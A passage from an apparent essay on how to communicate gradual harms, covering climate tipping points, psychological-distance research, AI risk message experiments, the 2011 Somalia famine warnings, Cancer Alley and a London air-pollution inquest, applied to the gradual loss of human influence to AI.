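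Social scientists first used the idea of a tipping point to describe white residents leaving American neighbourhoods, and Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made the phrase famous in 2000. Climate scientists adopted it soon afterwards, partly to convey urgency. In 2008, the climate scientist Tim Lenton and his co-authors worried that smooth projections could leave society "lulled into a false sense of security". Much the same concern later led Liu's team to the lake chart, but Lenton's team was warning about abrupt changes they believed could really occur.

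*'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) argues that the phrase now does more harm than good and covers changes with little in common. The loss of an ice sheet reinforces itself and cannot be undone on any useful timescale, but it is not abrupt by human standards. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point scientists proposed, but most no longer regard it as one because it shrinks in proportion to warming. Researchers have since applied the label to electric cars, food waste and social cohesion.

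The word "point" also implies more precision than scientists have. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries heat northwards. One review put the threshold for its collapse between 1.4 °C and 8 °C of warming. In some climate models, it collapses in one run but not in another under identical emissions, so those models have no single threshold temperature.

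Many people mistake 1.5 °C of warming for a tipping point, though governments chose it as a target to limit harm. Robert Kopp and colleagues found frequent references to "the 1.5 °C tipping point", and they cite evidence that the same confusion was common among climate negotiators in 2017. Kopp told Grist that if the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happens, people may stop trusting scientists. Others may decide it is too late to act. Kopp and his co-authors would rather tell the public that every fraction of a degree matters, and call the uncertain dangers "potential surprises".

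They also doubt that tipping points create the sort of urgency that changes policy. Governments tend to act after visible crises, such as floods and heatwaves, but a tipping point may be hard to recognise even as a system passes it. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing."

Lenton replied, also in Grist, that the critics had misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to define the term. He said that tipping points are real and well established, and that readers could wrongly conclude they do not exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. Scientific American's *Why ‘Tipping Points’ Are the Wrong Way to Talk about Climate Change* quotes a 2023 report by more than 200 scientists that treats the uncertainty as a reason for greater urgency. According to the report, the best models probably underestimate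 the danger.

The two sides disagree less about the climate than this exchange suggests. Kopp and colleagues accept that the AMOC could collapse and that losing an ice sheet would be grave. They mainly argue that using one label, "tipping point", for all these dangers misinforms people and fails to motivate them. Lenton argues that tipping points exist, which does not address this objection, and his evidence that the phrase works is his own experience.

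Experiments give neither side much support. *Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 851 Norwegian adults and found that only 13% could give a correct example or feature of a climate tipping point. About half the participants then read a short text on tipping points, and the rest read a text of similar length on climate change in general. Those who read about tipping points were slightly more concerned afterwards than the other group (d = 0.14, confidence interval 0.00 to 0.27). This figure overstates the text's effect, because they had also been slightly more concerned beforehand. The paper also reports a standardised difference of only 0.08.

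Kopp et al. and Nadeau et al. both discuss an earlier German experiment that compared a forecast of steady warming with one in which warming accelerated past tipping points. People who saw the accelerating forecast thought abrupt changes were more likely, so they had understood the message, but they did not consider climate change any riskier. They also felt no less able to act, which counts against the fear that talk of tipping points makes people give up. People who saw either forecast offered more money to environmental groups than people who saw no message, with no difference between the two forecasts.

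A dramatic portrayal can even make the event seem less believable. Bellamy (2023) describes a study of 404 people who went to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which the Atlantic circulation shuts down and much of the Northern Hemisphere freezes. They left more concerned about climate change, but thought abrupt change was less likely and further off than they had before. Presumably the speed and scale of the disaster in the film made abrupt change seem like fiction.

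A Norwegian study suggests that suddenness may be the wrong thing to emphasise. Nadeau and colleagues examined 153 written answers from people who tried to give an example of a tipping point. Of these, 46 mentioned that the change could not be undone, while only 8 mentioned that it might be abrupt or speed up. They suggest that people may worry more about permanent loss than about speed. They did not test this, but it would help explain why a lake that no longer freezes moves people more than a curve that bends upwards.

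### When a yes-or-no chart informs and when it invents a turning point

Dubey defended the lake chart to Grist, saying "We are not hoodwinking people," since both charts show the same amount of warming. He is right that the lake chart contains no false data, but according to his own team's explanation, it works partly by giving people the false belief that the change was sudden. A communicator who knows this has some duty to correct that belief.

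The easiest correction would be a caption saying that the winters warmed steadily, or a temperature graph beside the lake chart. Nobody knows how much of the chart's effect would remain. The correction should weaken it only a little if people respond mainly to the loss of skating, but if they respond mainly to a sudden change that they imagine, the corrected chart may work no better than a temperature graph. Testing this would be simple, and the result matters more for the ethics of the method than another demonstration that the lake chart works.

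A yes-or-no chart is most informative when its threshold already matters to people. Skaters, for example, need ice that will hold them. A chart of the years in which the temperature exceeded some round number uses an arbitrary threshold, unless something happens at that temperature.

Even when thresholds are real, people can choose which one to show. In the invented example, suppose the town also has a shallow pond that freezes below −1 °C and a deep reservoir that freezes only below −3 °C. Halfway through the eighty years, the pond still freezes in 69% of winters and the reservoir in 31%. A campaigner could cite the reservoir to say that the ice has mostly gone, while an opponent could cite the pond to say that it is mostly still there. It would help to choose the body of water before looking at the record, or to show all three.

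These problems are worse for gradual disempowerment, because people who warn of it say that there may never be a decisive moment. In the imaginary case of Ruth, the housing officer whose AI system ranks families for council flats, a chart could mark each month in which a human officer changed the ranking at least once. Every month would be marked at first, but later there would be long gaps, and most viewers would conclude that people lost control of housing in a particular year.

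That year would depend heavily on how many cases the office handles. Suppose officers overrule the system in 2 of every 1,000 cases. An office with 100 cases a month would have no overrides in about 82% of months, while one with 1,000 would have none in about 14%. Officers have the same small influence in both offices, but the chart would make the smaller office look automated and the larger one look supervised.

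A false threshold would also make the warning easier to dismiss. If campaigners announced that people would lose control once AI systems made half of all hiring decisions, critics could wait until that happened and point out that life went on as before. Kopp has the same worry about 1.5 °C, but the 'problem is harder for AI because Kulveit and colleagues expect life to go on much as before for some time. People might also relax before the threshold and despair after it, though the argument for gradual disempowerment implies that each loss of influence matters and that many are reversible.

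Tipping-point language fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk better, since her account ends with a trigger that sets off an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment could also have a threshold, the point after which people have no realistic way to regain their influence. But that threshold might be as hard to locate as the one for the Atlantic currents, and people could pass it without knowing.

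Communicators could instead present particular losses without claiming that they add up to a turning point. Princeton residents did not need a theory of abrupt climate change to miss skating on Lake Carnegie. In Ruth's office, the equivalent might be the last year in which a family refused a flat could speak to someone with the power to change the decision. A reader can understand why that matters without believing that humanity lost control then. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people enjoyed skating, whereas many applicants may prefer the faster system.

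## The view that distant harm should be told through present, personal harm

People can accept from a chart that something has been lost without believing that the loss affects them. Many climate communicators therefore advise starting with harm that is happening now, nearby, to people the audience can identify with. A campaigner in Leeds, for example, would talk about flooded streets there instead of polar bears. For AI, the same advice would mean talking first about a neighbour who lost her job or a child who has grown attached to a chatbot, and only later, if at all, about humanity losing its influence.

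### Psychological distance and the advice drawn from it

Psychological distance is how far off a risk feels in time, space, likelihood or social group. To a shopkeeper in Leeds, a flood that may strike Bangladesh in 2080 is distant in all four respects, unlike last winter's flood in the next street. Psychologists often explain the effects of distance with construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in concrete detail. For example, someone moving house next year imagines a fresh start, but the night before the move they think about packing the last boxes.

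Communicators concluded that if people do little about climate change because it feels remote and abstract, bringing it closer should make them do more. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) cites the familiar photograph of a polar bear on a shrinking block of ice as an image that makes the problem seem abstract.

The theory does not quite support the lesson. According to *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, it predicts that nearness will change how people decide but will not in itself make them more willing to act. Two experiments in the paper fit this prediction. People who thought about climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when judging the risk and deciding what to support, while people who thought about it as near relied more on fear. So a flood in the next street might give residents a new reason to support a policy without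 increasing the number who support it.

### Evidence that climate change already feels close

The advice also assumes that most people see climate change as distant. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found that most people in opinion polls said it was happening now and close by. Those who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer did not reliably lead to more action. The experiments in *Whose house is on fire* suggest one reason. Changing when the harm would happen, or whom it would affect, did not consistently change how distant climate change felt.

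The mistaken belief that the public sees warming as remote may itself do damage. Grist describes how people came to cite an early British study for the opposite of what it had found. Anne van Valkengoed told Grist that the myth could help explain why people underestimate how much others care. People who think others are unconcerned have less reason to join a campaign, and politicians who think so have less reason to vote for a carbon tax.

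The review is a strong reason to doubt the standard advice on climate change, but it applies less readily to AI. Climate change has been in the news for decades, while gradual disempowerment is new to most people and could well feel distant to them. Polls also record only what people say when asked, and a person can sincerely agree that climate change is here and still worry more about the rent.

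### A tournament of climate messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 promising interventions collected from behavioural scientists, including one that followed this advice by aiming to reduce psychological distance. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage.

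The researchers measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, which was to search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree.

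| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Gain over control group | What reducing distance did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Reducing psychological distance | 2.3 points | Had the largest effect of the 11 |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6 points | Raised support, mainly among people who already believed at least moderately |
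| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% | Had a smaller effect |
| Trees planted (0–8) | None | None | Appeared to reduce planting |

The gain in belief was small, but average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for a larger one. Reducing distance also raised belief among sceptics who had started below 35, but it did little for their support for climate policy.

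The result for trees is probably less bad than it looks. The exercises that seemed to reduce planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other exercises increased planting, but reducing distance did not. A shorter exercise might do better, but nothing in the tournament suggests that making climate change feel close leads people to work harder to stop it.

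The letter's effect counts against the view that a message has to be about the present. The letter asked people to imagine someone who will live with the consequences later, and it raised policy support across almost the whole range from sceptics to firm believers. Nixon distrusted appeals about grandchildren, but on this measure a similar appeal did better than a message about harm here and now. The letter may have worked because it made a distant harm feel personal without presenting it as closer in time.

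Making a problem personal does not always help, either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which reports a later tournament, found that telling people about their own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour. That message is about personal responsibility rather than personal harm, but communicators often treat the two as equally good ways to make climate change feel personal.

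### Ranking messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the advice on AI. The researchers, who wanted to use the results, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn what would best persuade people to do something about AI, for example by adding their names to a petition or writing to their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

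They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. There were 15,945 questions in all, so each message appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score about 0.2.

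Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero, so the order of the themes depends partly on the wording of individual messages.

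MaxDiff is a good way to find out which of several messages people prefer, because respondents cannot rate everything highly. But this forced choice also means that it cannot show whether a message works. Respondents pick one "best" and one "worst" message in every question, so the scores must balance out at zero, and some theme will come last even if all 18 messages are persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond what this test can show when they conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". Their respondents found the existential messages less compelling than messages about jobs, but the test did not ask them to take any action, such as signing something.

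*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows that people can respond to the larger claim when they have time to consider it. After a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The shift was largest among people who knew least about the subject beforehand. The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, and their initial median of 50% suggests that they were already unusually worried. A campaign cannot expect people scrolling through their phones to give the claim as much time.

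None of the six themes in the MaxDiff test was a gradual loss of human influence. Jobs, inequality and existential risk in the broad sense overlap with it, but the test did not rank the claim itself. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers that have no connection to their own lives, though they acknowledge that they are inferring this from research in other fields. The first two explanations need not apply to a gradual loss of influence, which could happen without anybody dying and without exponential growth. The third does apply, because few people have thought of their usefulness to an employer or a government as a source of power.

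The people who ran the test also had a stake in its subject. They worked for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they openly argue in the paper for mobilising the public to demand stronger AI policy. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, and they report a finding that complicates their own strategy. Jobs came first in the test of what would move people to act. But although people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, they rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

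Describing a particular victim may raise more concern than describing a general theme. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which every story about AI harm increased readers' concern, but stories about identifiable individuals did so more than statistical ones. Readers also found the individual stories more vivid, which seemed to account for the difference. This supports Nixon's advice to show slow harm through individual people. But this approach favours harms that already have victims, and few people would describe themselves as victims of gradual disempowerment.

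### Nearer dates and gloomier speeches

If distance were the main obstacle, an earlier date for the harm should worry people more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date.

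*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a warning of disruption within two years. The three groups that read forecasts did not differ significantly from one another, so the result does not show that distant dates are more frightening. When the researchers combined the groups, reading any forecast made people modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but it did not change their support for retraining, a universal basic income or other government responses.

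The experiment changed only one part of psychological distance, and a date in a short text is a weak way to make a danger feel close. People might also react differently now, after more than two further years of AI progress. But the result adds a practical difficulty, because a forecast that brings a harm closer in time can also make it harder to believe. Climate campaigners seldom face this problem with a flood that has already happened.

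Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied political action in a larger experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three versions of a short speech by a fictional politician about automation and AI, except for a control group, which read no speech. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and gains going to "tech tycoons", and the third presented both possibilities. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions.

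In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic speech increased demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. It had no significant effect on their willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced it by 3.0 and 3.5 points.

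So none of the speeches mobilised people overall. The estimated effect of the pessimistic speech is an increase of 0.8 points (95% confidence interval roughly −1.7 to 3.3), so a small benefit remains possible. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than this result, because the speech most like a campaigner's warning did not reduce signing. The drop after the other two speeches came mainly from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. Perhaps hearing that AI might turn out well gave them a reason to wait.

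One exception was people over 65, among whom the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points. If the result holds up, the people most easily persuaded by a warning about work include many retirees. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that older Americans responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, which makes the result more believable. But Battiston and colleagues examined many subgroups, so some differences will have arisen by chance.

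This fits another finding, that the speeches did not make people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. If anything, readers became slightly more optimistic about their own prospects, even as those who read the pessimistic speech wanted more intervention. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were responding to what AI might do to society rather than to them personally. A present harm may therefore persuade people because it is happening to somebody, even if it never affects them personally.

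Talking about jobs also had a short-lived effect. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups. Elections and the fall of the German government had happened in the meantime, but the effects in the climate fiction experiment by Schneider-Mayerson and his colleagues had also faded after a month.

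Willingness to sign was also much higher than actual signing. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition on the website, and the researchers could not trace these signatures to the speeches people had read. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one.

### Whether people can worry about both

Some critics fear that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from biased algorithms, disinformation and other harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

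People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. Headlines about catastrophe made them more afraid of it, but did not reduce their concern about discrimination or lost jobs. This is good evidence that the two worries do not compete in a person's mind, at least over the length of a survey. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open how existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and the two worries may still compete there.

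A campaigner who begins with jobs needs to know whether hearing about present harms makes people more receptive to warnings about a larger danger. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments around the opposite concern, that warnings about the larger danger make people care less about present harms. Their result is still encouraging for the campaigner, because it suggests that adding such a warning to a message does not have this effect.

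### Do present harms lead to the larger claim or replace it?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over everyday harms, such as those involving jobs or children's chatbots, can push politicians to require safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also guard against catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause, the environment. They do not test this "spillover", and they accept that campaigns could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

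Some surveys suggest that people already connect the different dangers. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 AI concerns and found that those who worried a lot about one tended to worry about the rest. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), American voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, in which an already rigged system uses new technology against them. Neither finding shows that one concern causes another, because people who distrust the powerful may simply worry about all of these things.

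A message test by the Institute for Family Studies, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to gradual disempowerment. It measured how American voters responded to statements by prominent people with strong views on AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement said that AI was working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and installing a rich and powerful elite. The statement concerns lost standing and power as well as lost wages. However, it names a culprit, so its popularity supports a warning about a powerful few more clearly than a warning about a process that nobody controls. The result is also limited because agreeing with a statement is much easier than acting on it.

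Other evidence suggests that concern about a specific harm does not spread far beyond it. The Argument reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which it describes as the two most exposed to AI. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers watched videos of AI performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for traditional redistribution. When people see AI threatening a particular kind of work, they may want to protect only that work.

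Whether this matters depends on the harm. Job loss is already part of gradual disempowerment, so a communicator can connect the two by explaining that people who lose their jobs lose the power to strike as well as their wages. Chatbots' harm to children has no such direct connection. A law could make every chatbot safe for teenagers while companies and ministries kept replacing their staff with AI. Safety tests before release would not necessarily help either, because they are designed to detect systems that misbehave, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence to systems that do what their owners want.

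Even employment can be a misleading measure of how much power people have. Ruth, the imaginary housing officer, keeps her job throughout but no longer decides anything, so a campaign about unemployment would count her as a success. If wages rise at first, as in the simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, a campaign that had relied on falling wages would lose credibility just as people were losing leverage.

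The usual remedies for job loss could also leave the larger problem in place. A state income for everyone would replace lost wages but would not restore the leverage people had as workers. A campaign about job loss could win such a remedy and leave the public less inclined to listen to the rest of the argument, about disempowerment.

On balance, present harms seem to be a good way to get people to listen, but there is little sign that people connect them to the larger claim on their own. The communicator has to make that connection, and should choose a harm that is already an example of lost influence. One example is the family at Ruth's office who can no longer reach anyone with the power to change a decision. Their case is present and personal, and it would still be a problem even if nobody had lost a job.

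An experiment could settle much of this. One group would read about a worker who lost her job to AI, a second about people losing influence over institutions, and a third about the worker followed by an explanation of how her loss fits the larger pattern. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence similar to the third message, moving from current to emerging to future problems, on the basis of focus groups. The researchers would then ask about a remedy for job loss, such as unemployment pay, and a remedy for lost influence, such as a right to appeal to a human official who can overturn a decision. If the story about the worker raised support only for unemployment pay, the present harm would have replaced the larger claim in readers' minds.

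## The view that being seen is not enough

Some researchers doubt that people neglect slow harm because they do not see it clearly or do not feel that it concerns them. Stories, charts and local examples all rest on that assumption. These researchers point out that slow harm is often plain to the people who suffer it, and sometimes to governments too. They attribute this neglect to whose account others believe and who has to act on it.

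### "Out of sight" to whom?

In Nixon's definition, slow violence happens "out of sight". In *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (2019), the geographer Thom Davies asks who it is out of sight for. Between 2016 and 2018, he did fieldwork in Freetown, Louisiana, a small settlement that former slaves founded in 1872. It lies between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, on an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries. Many residents call the area Cancer Alley.

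One resident, whom Davies calls Daisy, had lived in Freetown for seventy years and had 118 large storage tanks within two miles of her home. She told him the grass no longer turned as green as it used to, and the air was sometimes so full of gas she could hardly breathe. Her neighbours described dying trees and said certain birds and frogs had disappeared. Some showed him cracks in their doorframes, which they blamed on pile-driving and buried pipes.

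Davies uses "slow observation" to describe the knowledge people gain by watching one place change over decades. He admits that he often could not see the changes himself. Residents have time to notice damage that happens too slowly for a visitor to see.

Residents told Davies that the companies and the state regulator frequently ignored their complaints. In 2016, a law clinic argued on behalf of environmental groups that a proposed methanol plant would violate civil rights law, because its pollution would fall disproportionately on Black residents. The plant got its permits anyway. Davies concludes that slow violence continues because the stories of people like these residents "do not count", and that a shortage of moving stories has little to do with it.

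Davies's fieldwork is good evidence that people in Freetown notice gradual change and describe it vividly. It is weaker evidence about why officials disregard them, since he learned of the officials' behaviour mainly from residents. A regulator might believe everything Daisy says about her garden and still doubt that a particular plant caused a particular cancer. Davies accepts that the effects on health are contested, and interviews cannot settle that dispute.

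The disagreement with Nixon is also narrower than it first appears. Nixon writes that slow violence seems "uneventful" to those who live far from it, and that arguments over what counts as violence are partly about "who bears the social authority of witness". In domestic abuse, his example, a broken nose is a different kind of evidence from months without enough food or company. He also says that poor communities who complain of pollution rarely get sustained scientific help, and often face well-funded efforts to spread doubt.

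They differ more over the remedy. Nixon wants writers to act as go-betweens, while Davies fears that turning decades of experience into something quick and catchy will displace the residents' own accounts. A campaign with a small budget might have to choose between hiring a film-maker and helping residents keep dated records that a court or permit hearing would accept, and Davies's argument supports keeping the records.

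### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

In Somalia in 2011, the warnings came from experts paid to give them. They worked for the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and a food security unit run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) reports that the two groups produced 78 bulletins and held more than 50 briefings for aid agencies and donors between August 2010 and July 2011. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) records that in March 2011 they warned specifically of famine. The UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July.

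The warnings had almost no effect on funding. Bailey reports that the UN's appeal for Somalia had raised $309 million by the day of the declaration and $625 million by 20 August, so donors gave more in one month than in the previous seven. The amount agencies requested had also stayed flat. Seal and Bailey explain in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (2013) that agencies thought it politically unrealistic to ask for more.

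The UN published no running estimate of deaths during the emergency. The first thorough estimate, *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013), put the toll at 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. About half were children under five. Excess deaths are those beyond what would have happened anyway, so the researchers subtracted a baseline death rate from the actual one and multiplied the difference by the population. They took death rates from household surveys where they could and used a statistical model to fill the gaps. The baseline is the least certain part. With two other baselines, which they trusted less, the toll could be as low as 143,000.

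About 120,000 of these people, just under half the total, died before the declaration, according to Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). Other figures make this plausible. UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) reports about 30,000 excess deaths a month between May and August 2011. At that rate, about 80,000 people would have died between 1 May and 20 July. The other 40,000 would have died over the previous seven months, when the death rate was already rising, according to Checchi and Robinson.

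A famine declaration is bound to come late because of how the UN and its partners define famine. As CARE International's *The mathematics of crisis* explains, the conditions include acute malnutrition above 30% and more than two deaths a day for every 10,000 people. In a district of 100,000, that means more than 20 deaths a day, compared with the five to eight implied by Checchi and Robinson's baseline for the region. The declaration presents a gradual disaster as binary, and it did get donors' attention. But CARE International says that agencies can be left waiting for a declaration to get money that would have done more good earlier.

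Politics explains much of the delay in Somalia. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the worst-hit areas, and Western governments were trying to weaken it. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, and aid workers feared prosecution under US anti-terrorism law if supplies reached the group. Al Shabaab also banned many agencies and reportedly stopped people from fleeing. Seal and Bailey conclude that preventing famine was not the main aim of any of the powers involved.

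But the war cannot be the whole explanation, because Save the Children's *Un pericoloso ritardo* ("A dangerous delay") found the same slow response to early warnings in Ethiopia, Kenya and Djibouti. Familiarity with hunger in Somalia may also have made the warnings seem less urgent. KFF's *FAO, Famine Early Warning Systems Network Release Report Estimating Death Toll* quotes Chris Hillbruner, an adviser at FEWS NET, who thought the international community had "become used to" hunger in the south of the country. An aid worker told Bailey that the map of Somalia "is painted red every year".

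### A cause of death in London

Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah lived about 30 metres from the South Circular, one of London's busiest roads. She died in February 2013, aged nine, after nearly 30 hospital admissions for asthma in three years. An inquest in 2014 did not consider air pollution. Her mother, Rosamund, kept campaigning, and the asthma specialist Stephen Holgate later linked Ella's attacks to pollution near her home. The High Court ordered a second inquest, and in December 2020 the coroner, Philip Barlow, ruled that air pollution had contributed to her death. She was the first person in Britain to have air pollution recorded as a cause of death.

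British health officials already attributed between 28,000 and 36,000 deaths a year to long-term exposure to polluted air, but those figures came from population statistics, which do not identify the people who died. The inquest identified one of them, and its finding gave her mother's account the authority of a court.

The case also complicates Davies's argument. The authorities knew that nitrogen dioxide near Ella's home exceeded legal limits, but nobody had told her mother that pollution could be making the asthma worse. The coroner found that if her mother had known, she would have taken steps that might have saved Ella. Unlike the residents of Freetown, who suspected a harm that officials would not confirm, Ella's family in London needed measurements that officials already had. Making a harm visible can therefore still save lives, provided the people exposed to it can see it.

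The official response was slow and partial. In April 2021, Barlow called for legally binding limits on fine particles in line with World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, which then recommended an annual average of no more than 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Later that year, the WHO halved its recommended level to 5. In 2023, the government set a legal target of 10 for England, to be met by the end of 2040. A bill known as Ella's Law, which would create a right to clean air, passed the House of Lords but did not become law. In 2024, the government settled a legal claim by Ella's mother.

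London did move faster. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, extended the charge on polluting vehicles to inner London in 2021 and to the whole city in 2023, and often spoke of Ella when defending it. But he had announced the first extension in 2018, before the second inquest, so the ruling cannot have caused it. The inquest established what had happened to Ella and helped people who already wanted cleaner air to argue for it, but it did not force the government to adopt the coroner's recommendation quickly.

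### Why governments leave known problems alone

Political scientists call problems of this kind creeping crises. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020), by Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard, defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across borders. Smaller events foreshadow it, public attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities only partly deal with it. Unlike slow violence, a creeping crisis does not have to go unseen.

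The start of an ordinary crisis signals to officials that they should set other work aside, and it often gives them access to money and legal powers. A creeping crisis gives no such signal. Each warning event, such as one failed rainy season or one child's asthma attack, can seem like an isolated problem. Responsibility may also be split among several departments, none of which has to solve the problem.

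The officials who could act early often have good personal reasons to wait. Drawing on interviews with 30 people at donors, aid agencies and warning systems, Bailey found that donor officials worried most about spending money on a crisis that never came, because others could easily trace the decision to them and it could damage their careers. They worried less about paying too late. Inside aid agencies, it was often unclear who should decide. Staff in the affected country might email a warning to headquarters and feel they had done their part.

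Officials can have an incentive to wait even when acting early is clearly better. Suppose a warning has a 60% chance of being right, early help would cost $10 million and prevent the crisis, and a late response would cost $50 million. Waiting would cost $30 million on average, three times as much as acting early, without counting any deaths. But an official who acts early will see no crisis whether the warning was right or wrong, and so may never be able to show that the money was well spent.

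This is a serious problem for the idea that communication can solve slow harm, because a clearer bulletin would not have changed the official's incentives. Public pressure might change them if voters punished governments for ignoring warnings as readily as for wasting money, but people would have to care about a disaster before it happened.

### Deciding in advance when to act

A pre-agreed trigger is meant to avoid this problem. Donors, governments and agencies choose a measure, set a threshold and commit to a response while nothing is wrong. When the measure crosses the threshold, the money is paid without further debate. Kenya, for instance, has paid extra cash to households in its dry northern counties when satellite images showed that vegetation had fallen below a set level.

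Bailey recommends a series of triggers instead of a single alarm. The first would release a small sum for planning and "no regret" measures, which are worth having even if the rains come. Larger payments would follow as the forecast became more certain. An official who follows such a plan has some protection from blame, because colleagues and donors have already accepted the risk of a false alarm.

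Triggers have a mixed record in drought aid. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that sells drought insurance to governments, paid about $26 million to Senegal, Mauritania and Niger early in 2015, before the UN had launched its appeal for the region. In Malawi the following year, millions of people needed food, but the insurer's model calculated that the drought was too mild for a payment. A review found that many farmers had switched to a faster-growing maize than the model assumed. The insurer eventually paid about $8 million, months after the harvest had failed.

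A trigger that allows quick payouts can therefore still miss a disaster if the way people live has changed since its measure was chosen. Local people in Malawi could see the hunger that the model missed. This supports Davies's case for local witnesses and suggests that they need a way to challenge any trigger.

A response also needs more than money. Seal and Bailey list five things agencies need to act on a famine warning: a presence in the area, access to the people in need, enough funding, the capacity to do the work, and legal protection. A trigger directly addresses only the funding. The World Food Programme had left southern Somalia in January 2010, and automatic payments would not have brought it back. Seal and Bailey also expect donor governments to resist automatic funding because it would take decisions away from them.

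### Does "slow violence" describe a loss of influence to AI?

Some writers already apply Nixon's term to AI, but they mean physical damage. *Environmental Slow AI* (Utz, 2026) uses it for the energy, water and hardware that generative AI consumes and the waste it produces. A user sees a chat window, while the data centre, its cooling system and the chip factory are somewhere else. Utz cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took 6% of the water supply of West Des Moines, Iowa, in one month. This use is close to Nixon's own, since the damage is material and often falls on people who don't benefit.

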